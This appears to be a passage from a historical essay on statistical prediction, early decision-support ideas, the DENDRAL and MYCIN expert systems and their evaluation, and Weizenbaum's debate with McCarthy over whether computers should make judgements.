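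These studies were few and uneven, and Meehl thought an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that clinicians who were free to override a formula tended to see too many exceptions and were less accurate than the formula alone.

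Statisticians normally choose a formula's weights by fitting them to past cases. In "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979), Dawes showed that one can often skip this step. He put the predictors on the same scale, with higher numbers always predicting a better outcome, and added them with equal weights. One of his data sets covered 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty had rated some years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated with these later ratings at 0.19. An equally weighted sum of three predictors from the application files correlated with them at 0.48, and a sum with fitted weights, tested on cases not used for fitting, at 0.38.

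The comparison is a bit unfair to the committee, because the people it rated lowest never enrolled and so were never rated later. Equal weights are also not always the most accurate. When 29 clinicians judged from a personality test whether 861 patients were neurotic or psychotic, their average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28, compared with 0.34 for equal weights and 0.46 for fitted weights. Equal weighting does best when there are few past cases, because fitted weights then pick up chance patterns in the sample.

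Dawes also reported results for formulas fitted to copy each clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. The formulas' accuracy was 0.31, slightly higher than the clinicians' own, probably because a person, unlike a formula, weighs the same evidence differently on different days. If so, part of what looks like tacit knowledge in such tasks is inconsistency.

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published the largest comparison, a meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical rules were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent. The experts' experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when they had interview data. In an earlier discussion of this research,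 Grove and Meehl attributed the few studies in which experts clearly did better to chance and to the experts having had more information than the formula.

Later reviews support this finding. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate in counselling and mental health. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found a larger gap in hiring and admissions. Predictions of job performance had an average correlation with actual performance of 0.44 when a formula combined the information and 0.28 when experts did. These reviews share some studies with the earlier one, so they are not fully independent, but the finding has held up well for the tasks that psychologists have studied. It is mostly about how information is combined, and that information can include human judgements, such as an interviewer's rating of how clearly someone explains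 an idea.

### Scoring two applicants

Suppose a university department has one place left and two applicants, Ana and Ben. For each predictor, the department subtracts the average for all applicants from each applicant's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. Test scores average 150 with a standard deviation of 10, so Ana's 165 becomes (165 − 150) / 10 = 1.5. The department does the same with college grades (average 3.2, standard deviation 0.4) and referees' ratings (average 7, standard deviation 1).

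| | Ana's figure | Ana, standardised | Ben's figure | Ben, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 165 | +1.5 | 145 | −0.5 |
| College grades | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.6 | +1.0 |
| Referees' rating | 7.5 | +0.5 | 7.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | | +1.5 | | +0.7 |

Ana gets the place. Suppose the department had been predicting first-year exam marks, and someone suggests it should care about who finishes the degree. It checks its records and finds that grades and referees' ratings predict finishing but the test does not. Without the test, Ana scores 0 and Ben scores 1.2, so Ben gets the place, although the arithmetic was correct both times.

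Past cases can show which predictors are associated with finishing the degree, but not whether finishing is what the department should want. It might instead want graduates who do original research, or who go on to work in places with few psychologists. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had written in 1974 that the trick was to "decide what variables to look at and then to know how to add". Someone also has to decide what the variables should predict. In the Oregon data, that was the faculty's later opinion of the students, which the formula predicted better than one group of professors did.

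The choice of weights can also hide a value judgement. Whether a test deserves the same weight as grades is a factual question if the aim is to predict marks, but a department that weights them equally because it admires cleverness and hard work equally is stating a preference, even though the resulting numbers are the same. Decision theorists avoid this confusion by keeping the probability of an outcome separate from its utility, a number for how good or bad it is.

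### Designing computers to help people think

Some researchers wanted computers to help people make the decisions that Simon hoped to program. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist at a Massachusetts research firm, set out the idea in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He complained that in many automated systems "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped", and that their main duties were the tasks engineers could not feasibly automate. The refinery operators who waited for the computer to fail were in this position.

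In 1957 Licklider had kept a record of how he spent his working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. To compare several studies of how well people understand speech through noise, for example, he spent hours converting the results to a common scale, and then needed only seconds to see the answer. He proposed that computers should do this kind of preparation, while people should set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. People would also deal with situations too unlikely for anyone to have programmed a response.

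Licklider left the value-laden choices to people, but mostly because he thought people were better at them. He argued that people were flexible and could take in many things at once, while computers were fast and exact but could do only a few simple operations at a time. Like Fitts's list, this argument gets weaker as machines improve, and Licklider acknowledged this. He expected machines eventually to surpass the human brain in most of its functions, and thought the partnership before then might last ten years or five hundred.

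In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated a person, their language, tools and methods, and their training in using them as a single system. He was less interested in dividing up the work between person and computer. His main example was an architect who sketches a building on a screen. The computer recalculates the structure after each change and can simulate a day's use to find where people would get in each other's way. The architect decides what to try next and whether the design is good.

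Engelbart left hunches, trial and error, and what he called the "feel for a situation" to people because he thought they came to understand complex problems only as they worked on them. That is a better reason to keep a person involved than slow hardware. If the architect learns what she wants by seeing a bad version of it, nobody could have given the computer her value premises at the start. Simon's three steps, which put values last, assume that the decision-maker already has them.

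Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton, at MIT's business school, brought the idea of support into management in "A Framework for Management Information Systems" (1971). They renamed Simon's programmed and nonprogrammed decisions "structured" and "unstructured" because they wanted words that described the problem rather than the computer. Simon had divided decision-making into noticing that a decision is needed, working out possible actions, and choosing among them. Gorry and Scott Morton called a decision structured if each of the three phases had a known method, unstructured if none did, and semi-structured if only some did.

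Their structured decisions included processing orders and controlling stock, which a computer could handle alone. Production scheduling and preparing a budget were semi-structured, and planning research was unstructured. For these they proposed "decision support systems", in which the computer handled the phases that had a known method and a manager handled the rest. Scott Morton had tried this with managers who planned the production and sale of laundry equipment. With a screen that let them compare plans together, their monthly planning took roughly half a day instead of about three weeks.

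Gorry and Scott Morton left people the parts of a decision for which no method yet existed, and they expected the boundary to move as research produced new methods. Their scheme was therefore a good guide to what a firm could automate in 1971, but less useful for identifying which decisions involved value judgements. They classed warehouse location as structured because a known method could find the cheapest site. Yet a firm that uses this method to move its warehouse out of a small town has still decided how much the jobs there count, even if it gave the computer only transport costs.

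## How the first expert systems were built and tested, 1965–1979

Newell and Simon had designed the General Problem Solver to use as little knowledge as possible about any one subject, so that its one method could work on many. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who had moved to Stanford University, came to nearly the opposite view while working on a problem in chemistry.

### DENDRAL and the knowledge principle

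In 1965 Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started work on DENDRAL, a program for finding the structure of unknown organic compounds. A chemist often knows how many atoms of each element a molecule contains and has to work out how they fit together. DENDRAL's data came from a mass spectrometer, which bombards a sample with high-energy electrons and records the masses of the fragments as a spectrum. The program used the spectrum to decide which kinds of structure to consider, generated the structures of those kinds, predicted how each would break up, and compared the predictions with the real spectrum.

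One piece of chemical knowledge can greatly shorten a search. The atoms in C₄H₁₀O, for example, can fit together in seven ways. Chemists know that such molecules tend to break at the bond on the far side of the carbon atom next to the oxygen. This should give a strong signal at mass 45 for two of the seven structures, and at 31 or 59 for the other five. If the strongest signal is at 45, only two candidates are left. The number of structures that such knowledge can exclude grows quickly with the size of the molecule. C₂₀H₄₂, a waxy hydrocarbon, has 366,319 possible structures.

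Feigenbaum and his colleagues concluded that DENDRAL owed its performance mainly to the chemical knowledge built into it. In 1977 he extended this to all such programs, arguing that their power comes chiefly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from how general or clever their reasoning is. The claim became known as the knowledge principle. If it was right, AI researchers needed to spend much of their time drawing out what experts know and writing it in a form a program can use. Feigenbaum called this work knowledge engineering.

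The Stanford researchers who built MYCIN, a program for advising on bacterial infections, described it and DENDRAL in a 1984 book. In the opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, they call DENDRAL the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general methods. Newell, who wrote the foreword, traces this emphasis instead to Joel Moses's 1967 MIT thesis on a program for solving integrals. He adds that DENDRAL began as a study of how scientists reason and only gradually became an expert system.

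DENDRAL was an imperfect test of the knowledge principle because it also had a powerful search procedure. That procedure used the rules of valence, which fix how many bonds each atom can form, to determine exactly which structures were possible. Few fields, and certainly not medicine, have rules that define the possible answers so exactly.

### A consultant, or a substitute for one

The MYCIN project began in 1972. Its founders were Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist from the DENDRAL team, and Stanley Cohen, Stanford's head of clinical pharmacology. They first planned a program that would monitor doctors' antibiotic prescriptions and warn them about bad ones. This would have required linking three separate hospital computers. The program would also have had to determine which drug was right, and a program that could do that could instead advise doctors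 directly, using the facts of the case they typed in.

There was good evidence that doctors needed help prescribing antimicrobial drugs. The opening chapter cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of 1,035 consecutive admissions to a community hospital. An expert panel reviewed the treatment of the 340 patients who had received these drugs, and judged 13 per cent of the decisions rational and 66 per cent clearly irrational.

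In their 1973 grant application, which the same chapter reprints in part, the builders promised doctors "consultative advice" on choosing a drug. They also promised that the program would explain its recommendations and that experts could teach it new rules. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) likewise described the program's performance "as a consultant". But the builders also wrote that such a system could "substitute for infectious disease experts when they are unavailable or inaccessible".

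MYCIN can fairly be described both as decision support for the treating doctor, who would still write the prescription, and as a replacement for the specialist whom that doctor would otherwise have phoned. However, its builders proposed it only for places and times where no specialist was available.

The builders wanted the doctor to remain in charge, partly because they thought doctors would reject anything else. In *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* they report that doctors seemed to prefer a tool to an "all-knowing" machine that gave its conclusions without justifying them. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) argued that people would be more likely to accept a program that could explain itself. These are reasons to think doctors would use such a program, but they don't settle who ought to decide.

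### Rules and an engine to run them

A doctor with a possibly infected patient has to decide whether the infection needs treatment, which organisms could be causing it, which drugs might work against them, and which of those suits the patient. A laboratory usually needs a day or two, sometimes longer, to identify an organism. A patient with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, may be too ill to wait. The doctor then has to choose drugs that cover several possible organisms.

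MYCIN had two main parts. The knowledge base held information about infections and eventually grew to between 450 and 500 if-then rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables. The inference engine applied the rules to each case and contained no medical knowledge.

The engine mostly reasoned backward, from a goal to the facts needed to reach it. In a typical consultation it went roughly as follows:

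1. The engine starts with the goal of finding the best treatment. A rule for that goal requires it to find out first which organisms need treating.
2. It collects every rule that draws a conclusion about the organisms and goes through each rule's conditions.
3. If it doesn't yet know whether a condition holds, finding out becomes a new goal, and it looks for rules that could settle it.
4. When it needs a fact that no rule can supply, it puts a question to the doctor.
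5. It carries on even after one rule has succeeded, because other rules may add evidence for the same organism or for a different one.

A separate procedure then chose the drugs. It looked for a combination that would cover all the likely organisms while keeping the number of drugs and their side effects low. The builders had hoped to express all of MYCIN's knowledge as rules, but this step involved too many comparisons to be written as rules.

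Separating the rules from the engine also let MYCIN's developers test the knowledge principle. They removed the medical rules and called the remaining program EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". With new rules, the same engine could interpret lung function tests or advise engineers on structural analysis. This is decent evidence that MYCIN's performance depended mainly on its knowledge, since the engine couldn't answer any questions without it. But the engine worked well only on problems that resembled diagnosis, where the program has a fixed set of data and a list of possible answers, and was poorly suited to planning and design. Specialised knowledge seems to have mattered most once somebody had found a method of reasoning that suited the task. According to Wyatt, a later reviewer at University College London, the release of EMYCIN encouraged widespread experiments with expert systems in the early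 1980s.

### One consultation and the steroids rule

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces part of a consultation about a patient called J. Smith. It involves Rule 543, the steroids rule, which in slightly simplified English reads:

IF the infection that needs treatment is meningitis, and only circumstantial evidence is available, and the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids,

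THEN there is evidence that the organism may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

"Circumstantial" here means that the laboratory has not yet found an organism, so the program has to rely on the patient's history and condition. The numbers measure how strongly the rule supports each organism, with a separate number for *Pseudomonas*.

By question 23, MYCIN had already established the first three conditions of Rule 543. The question was whether J. Smith was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weak defences against infection. Instead of answering, the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN displayed Rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The doctor typed WHY again and got Rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. After a third WHY, MYCIN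 displayed Rule 543 and the three conditions that already held.

The doctor answered NO. Rules 343 and 395 then applied in turn, so MYCIN concluded that J. Smith had not received steroids. Rule 543 failed on its fourth condition, so it added nothing to the evidence for *E. coli*. After the consultation, the doctor asked whether MYCIN had considered steroids, and then how it had concluded that the patient had not received them. MYCIN's replies traced the conclusion back through Rule 395 to question 23.

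These explanations needed only a simple mechanism. The engine kept a list of its current goals and the rules it had used. It answered WHY by displaying the rule that had led to the question, and each further WHY moved the explanation up one goal. It answered HOW by displaying the rules that had established a fact, or by reporting that the doctor had typed the fact in.

Because of the chain, MYCIN never had to ask about steroids directly, but the result depended on the doctor and the rule-writer meaning the same thing by "compromised host". A doctor who took the term to mean alcoholics and people with leukaemia might answer NO for a patient on steroids, and the program would then rule steroids out with complete certainty. A doctor who typed WHY could catch this, so WHY and HOW gave doctors a real chance to disagree if they had time to use it. The Dutch officials who pressed a button to accept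 a student grant had no comparable view of the reasoning, at least in the published description.

MYCIN's explanations cited its rules but not the reasons for them. Steroids weaken the immune system, which leaves a patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body. Clancey points out that MYCIN had no record of this. Doctors needed to know it to judge whether Rule 543 made sense for an unusual patient, but they could learn from MYCIN only that the rule existed.

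### Certainty factors

MYCIN's experts used phrases such as "lends credence to" when they described how a symptom related to a diagnosis. DENDRAL's rules had given definite conclusions, without such qualifications. MYCIN's builders therefore attached a certainty factor to most of its rules, a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly the evidence supports or counts against the conclusion.

Suppose J. Smith had been taking steroids. Rule 543 would have supported *E. coli* at 0.4. If another rule supported it at 0.6, MYCIN would have combined them using the formula X + Y(1 − X):

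0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76

The first rule leaves 0.6 of the distance to certainty, and the second covers 60 per cent of what is left. The rules can be applied in any order, and no number of uncertain rules can take the total past 1.

A rule also counts for less when its own conditions are uncertain. The engine multiplies the rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. The builders' *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows this with the records of a real Stanford patient. MYCIN had given bacterial meningitis a certainty of 0.98, and Rule 545 supported *E. coli* at 0.75, so the rule contributed 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735, which the program displayed as 0.74. After Rule 557 the figure was 0.93. This appears to be a running total, because if both rules contributed 0.735, the formula gives 0.735 + 0.735 × (1 − 0.735), or 0.93. MYCIN recommended ampicillin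 and gentamicin, with doses for a man of 70 kg. When the user ruled out ampicillin, it offered penicillin with gentamicin instead.

Evidence against a conclusion needed different treatment. At first MYCIN added up the evidence on each side and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine favourable rules might reach 0.999, and a single unfavourable rule at 0.8 would then bring the result down to 0.199. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two values:

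(0.999 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.995

One unfavourable rule could no longer outweigh all the others.

When the builders wrote a rule, they asked the expert how much more strongly he believed the conclusion once he knew that the conditions held. The resulting number, called a certainty factor, is not a probability. If he had been thinking in probabilities, a finding that raised the chance of an infection from 20 to 60 per cent would have a certainty factor of (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. In practice, the answers also reflected the danger of leaving an organism untreated. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book, the builders concede that their attempt to justify certainty factors with probability theory was flawed, and describe the factors as a set of heuristics.

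The formula also assumes that each rule provides separate evidence. A high fever and a high white cell count are both signs of a severe infection, so two rules that use them may partly count the same evidence twice. Ten rules that each give only 0.1 combine to 0.65. The builders wanted some overlap, so that one missing test result would not ruin a consultation, and they adjusted the rules by hand to try to correct for double counting.

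MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown unless its certainty factor was above 0.2, mainly to avoid asking questions about very weakly supported possibilities. Two rules at 0.1 combine to 0.19, just below the threshold, while three combine to 0.27. This led to an argument within the team in 1976, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* preserves the members' messages. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, used values as low as 0.05 and relied on them to add up. William Clancey objected that a rule too weak to establish anything was not really a separate piece of knowledge, and that a total might pass 0.2 through a combination of findings that made no medical sense. Jan Aikins worried that specialists on the East Coast would probably disagree with the numbers, however carefully Stanford's specialists defined them.

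The exact certainty factors mattered less than this argument implies. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with the factors rounded to coarser and coarser scales. When they allowed only multiples of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but the recommended drugs never changed. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the drugs in three, partly because a single drug often works against several organisms. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result fits the knowledge principle fairly well, since rough numbers did little harm as long as the program had the right rules.

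### What specialists thought of the advice

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood), and Cohen and his colleague Stanton Axline were increasingly impressed. The builders recognised that praise from their own collaborators was weak evidence. They carried out three formal evaluations, which they compare in *The Problem of Evaluation*.

For his 1974 dissertation, Shortliffe asked five Stanford specialists to review MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteraemia. They approved of just under 75 per cent of it. A larger study, published in 1979, used 15 patients' charts and ten specialists, five of them from outside Stanford. Although the team had improved the rules considerably since the first study, the approval rate was again about 75 per cent.

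This figure seemed low for an expert, but it was hard to interpret because neither study had put human advice through the same test. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and there were signs in the first study that this made them stricter. Some reviewers in the second study took more than a year to return their forms.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN prescribed for each case using only a written summary. Five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with no time limit and any books they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a ninth human prescription.

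Eight specialists from other institutions then gave their own recommendation for each case and rated all ten prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one or that a computer was involved. A prescription counted as acceptable to a specialist if he considered it equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative. The last column of the table shows the number of cases in which a prescriber's drugs would not have worked against the organism that doctors later identified.

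| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed the organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
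| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The differences among the ten prescribers were larger than chance would easily explain (p < 0.01), though the student's low score probably explains much of this. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the statistical test also seems to have treated the evaluators rather than the patients as the sample, so it gives little indication of whether another ten patients would have produced the same order. MYCIN's builders concluded more carefully that outside specialists disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's specialists, and the data support that claim well.

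The experts often disagreed with one another. On average, the outside specialists accepted only 55.5 per cent of the faculty members' prescriptions. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis, as had four of the eight evaluators. The other four wanted to add a second drug, chloramphenicol, until the laboratory had identified the organism. They rated penicillin alone as unacceptable, so MYCIN's prescription did not win a majority.

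The ratings don't show whether the two groups disagreed about a fact, such as how likely penicillin alone was to fail, or agreed about the odds and differed over how much extra toxicity was worth accepting to reduce the risk. The county hospital's doctors did seem to lean towards caution. Their treatment never missed an organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

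This makes it hard to define a correct prescription. A prescriber can cover every organism by giving every patient several drugs, so the last column of the table can't be the only test. The builders' main standard was expert opinion, which can show that a program's advice resembles what specialists recommend, but not that patients do better on it. Nobody in this study treated a patient on MYCIN's advice or measured patient outcomes. Yu and colleagues say that the program's effect on patient care was still an open question.

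The study also tested only part of a doctor's job, because somebody else had already examined the patients, noticed what mattered and written it down. Like the studies that Meehl reviewed, it mostly compared how well people and a program combine information they already have. Yu and colleagues chose the cases by criteria, so that they would be varied and difficult, although the chapter that reports the careful summary calls them "randomly selected". Choosing such cases was a sensible way to test the limits of MYCIN's knowledge, but it means that 65 per cent is not an estimate of how MYCIN would have done with typical patients. The specialists would probably have agreed more often about routine cases.

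### Why it never reached the wards

The builders had intended from the start to test MYCIN in a hospital, but they never did, and they stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978. In *Major Lessons from This Work* they give several reasons:

- A consultation usually meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and few doctors wanted to type anything. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building.
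- Doctors could not volunteer an important fact. They had to wait for the program to ask about it.
- MYCIN ran only on expensive research computers, and it covered only bacteraemia and meningitis. No hospital was likely to buy such a machine for two kinds of infection.
- The medical funding ended after three years. Medical agencies wanted a finished product, while the later grants paid for AI research.

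Nobody used MYCIN routinely, and its builders' short explanation was its cost, its narrow coverage and the awkward way of communicating with it. Later accounts often blame legal liability, but the builders mention liability as a reason why doctors needed explanations.

The builders also admit they were wrong to assume that doctors would adopt the program if they documented a serious problem and the program performed well on it. Doctors at a teaching hospital either did not need help with prescribing or did not want it, and the doctors who might have wanted it worked elsewhere and had little contact with the project. A consultation also required the doctor to ask a machine for help, which the builders found "difficult to sell" in medicine.

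MYCIN needed a knowledgeable user because it had no common sense outside its rules. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once entered a male patient as the source of a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, and the program accepted it. Cheaper computers and a cable to the laboratory would have removed several obstacles to using MYCIN, but Stanford's doctors could still phone a specialist to discuss a case, and the program's builders report that doctors preferred to do this.

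## Weizenbaum's case that some choices should not be given to computers

MYCIN's builders tested whether specialists would accept its prescriptions. In 1976, while they were still adding to its rules, Joseph Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which argued that passing such a test would not justify giving a computer certain decisions. He thought it would be wrong to have a computer do the work of a judge or psychiatrist even if it reached the same conclusions as a good one. Weizenbaum was a professor of computer science at MIT and had helped to automate cheque processing for the Bank of America, so he was not opposed to automation in general.

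### What prompted the book

In 1966 Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to do most of the talking. The program looked for keywords in each sentence, chose the highest-ranked one, and used a rule attached to it to turn the user's words into a reply. In Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, a woman types that her mother takes care of her, and the program asks who else in her family does, although it had no information about what a mother is.

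Three reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum, according to lecture notes on the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* page. People wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested using such programs for treatment, and some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room.

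The therapists' suggestion troubled Weizenbaum most. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist, had written a similar program with two colleagues, and in 1966 they proposed that a computer might one day treat "several hundred patients an hour" in hospitals short of therapists. They added that it would make human therapists more efficient without replacing them. Weizenbaum asked what a psychiatrist must think he is doing when he treats a patient, if he can see the simplest parody of an interview as a step towards the real thing.

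Weizenbaum drew on the Vietnam War for examples of people who avoided moral questions by turning them into technical ones. The University of St Andrews lecture notes *Computer Power and Human Reason* recount his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, shows how much Weizenbaum took from the philosopher Hannah Arendt. He quoted her as writing that the policy makers of the period "did not judge; they calculated".

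Weizenbaum also described how the Pentagon's computers had turned reports of secret air raids on Cambodia into false reports for officials in Washington. He worried that people would treat a computer's output as something nobody had decided. In a 1972 article, which *The Limits of Computation* quotes, he had already complained that "no human is any longer responsible" for a machine's output, which leaves nobody to argue with. The Cambodian case supports this only in part, because people had arranged the falsification and Congress could question them about it.

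### Deciding, choosing and the two arguments

SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of Weizenbaum's book, describes his central contrast as one between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation and can in principle be programmed. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take in things nobody has reduced to numbers, such as emotions. Simon had used the two words interchangeably.

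Weizenbaum refuses to call a computer's decision a judgement because the computer reaches it "by the application of logic only" and could reach only one result (quoted in *Judging Computation*, Berry, 2024). This reason is weak. Adding a random number to the program would allow several results without making it wiser, and a good judge who always gave the same sentence in the same circumstances would still be judging. Weizenbaum needs to show that the judge understands something the computer does not, and most of his book is about that.

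*Judging Computation* quotes the main passage, on page 227, at length. Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, in the same sense that they can flip coins. He writes that they might even reach correct decisions, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concludes that the limits on using computers are a matter of what people ought to do, and that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

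The passage combines two arguments. One is about what a machine lacks:

1. Judging another person's life takes an understanding that people get from living a human life themselves.
2. A computer would learn about the world in a different way, so it would not have this understanding.
3. Nobody should give a task that needs this understanding to something without it.
4. So nobody should ask a computer to judge a defendant or treat a patient.

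The other argument would apply even if the machine were accurate:

1. A defendant or a patient is owed more than a correct result. Somebody has to reach it by understanding them as a person, and has to answer for it.
2. A computer that reached the correct result would have reached it in some other way.
3. So giving it the decision would wrong the defendant or the patient, however good its record.

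The argument about understanding depends on a claim about computers that evidence could weaken. If a program dealt with hundreds of unusual defendants as sensibly as a wise judge, it would be harder to insist that the program lacked something the task needed. The same evidence would not affect the argument about what people are owed. Weizenbaum seems to waver between the two arguments, because "always and necessarily" rules computers out permanently, whereas "not now" allows for a wise computer later.

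Weizenbaum's best support for the first premise of the argument about understanding is the example of a shy young man who asks a woman whether she will have dinner with him that evening. A program could represent the request, the meal and the time, but Weizenbaum doubted that it could grasp the longing for love behind the question, because people recognise that longing from their own lives.

### What judges know

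John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, once asked in a debate, "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?" According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy answered "nothing" and concluded that researchers could properly try to build programs that made judicial decisions. Weizenbaum called the question a "monstrous obscenity".

The insult left McCarthy's question unanswered. In his 1976 review of the book, McCarthy said he would stand by the question if "tell" meant "eventually tell", especially if the knowledge had to be something one person could reliably teach another. The second condition makes his position much easier to defend, but it excludes most of what was in dispute. A judge may learn to recognise a frightened witness by watching hundreds of them, yet be unable to teach this reliably to a colleague. Hubert Dreyfus argued more broadly that this kind of skill does not consist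 of rules. Still, a program that learns from examples might acquire such tacit knowledge too.

In an early draft of his review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum's book was hard to pin down because Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. He also took Weizenbaum to be claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed to a page where he had said that he could see no limit to how intelligent a computer might become. He claimed that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human intelligence in some human affairs, because the computer would have grown up differently.

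McCarthy (1976) answered two days later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, with the counterexample that people who are both deaf and blind can develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that a person can make up for very large gaps in experience. But a deaf-blind child still has a body, gets hungry, feels afraid and depends on a parent, and these are the experiences Weizenbaum thought mattered. The example doesn't show whether a computer could make up for lacking them too.

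McCarthy had called science the main source of knowledge, and Weizenbaum asked him how he knew who his own father was. McCarthy conceded the point and limited his claim to general knowledge. A judge deciding whether a mother is lying to protect her son relies heavily on the same kind of everyday knowledge. This knowledge may be hard to write down, but the fact that it isn't scientific doesn't by itself make it impossible to give to a program.

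Some of Weizenbaum's critics accepted the argument about understanding. Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, sent McCarthy a calmer version of the book's main points in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (Kuipers, 1976). He expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer. Social scientists, he argued, can say how much culture a psychiatrist needs to share with a patient, or a judge with a defendant, and a computer would be unsuitable by that standard. Kuipers called this a technical judgement rather than a moral one. If he is right, the objection could in principle be removed, like an objection to a judge who doesn't speak the defendant's language.

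Lederberg, the geneticist who had helped start DENDRAL, also thought this was the most persuasive part of the book. In his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that compassion and judgement need "the life-long experience of having been human". He concluded that people should hold human leaders to the same standard, a point Weizenbaum's admirers tend to leave out. Bad judges have also lived human lives, so that experience is not enough to make someone a good judge.

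### Whether a cure would be enough

The dispute about therapy tested the argument about what people are owed. McCarthy held that using a program for therapy, as Colby proposed, would be moral if it cured people, though he didn't think computer science could produce such a program yet. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. He feared that people treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this view of what it means to be human would do too much harm to human culture.

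McCarthy replied that lobotomy does not cure anyone if it destroys essential parts of the personality. He also suggested testing a therapy program for side effects, as doctors test any other treatment. This is a good reply to the worry about patients, because researchers could ask patients in a trial whether being treated by a machine made them think less of themselves. It is a weaker reply to the worry about culture, because a trial compares treated people with untreated people and would miss a gradual change in how everyone thinks about loneliness or grief.

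Weizenbaum offered no evidence of such a change, however, and described the claim as a belief. Lederberg raised two questions he thought researchers could investigate. One was whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or knew they were "at best talking to themselves" and found it useful. The other was whether the treatment worked and was worth its cost. He suggested that a program might help patients much as a book can. If so, the objection to therapy by machine would apply mostly to programs that pretend to understand.

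Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's founders, gave the most careful reply. His *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) reduced the book to an informal argument with two premises: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore whatever language cannot describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that need understanding and empathy.

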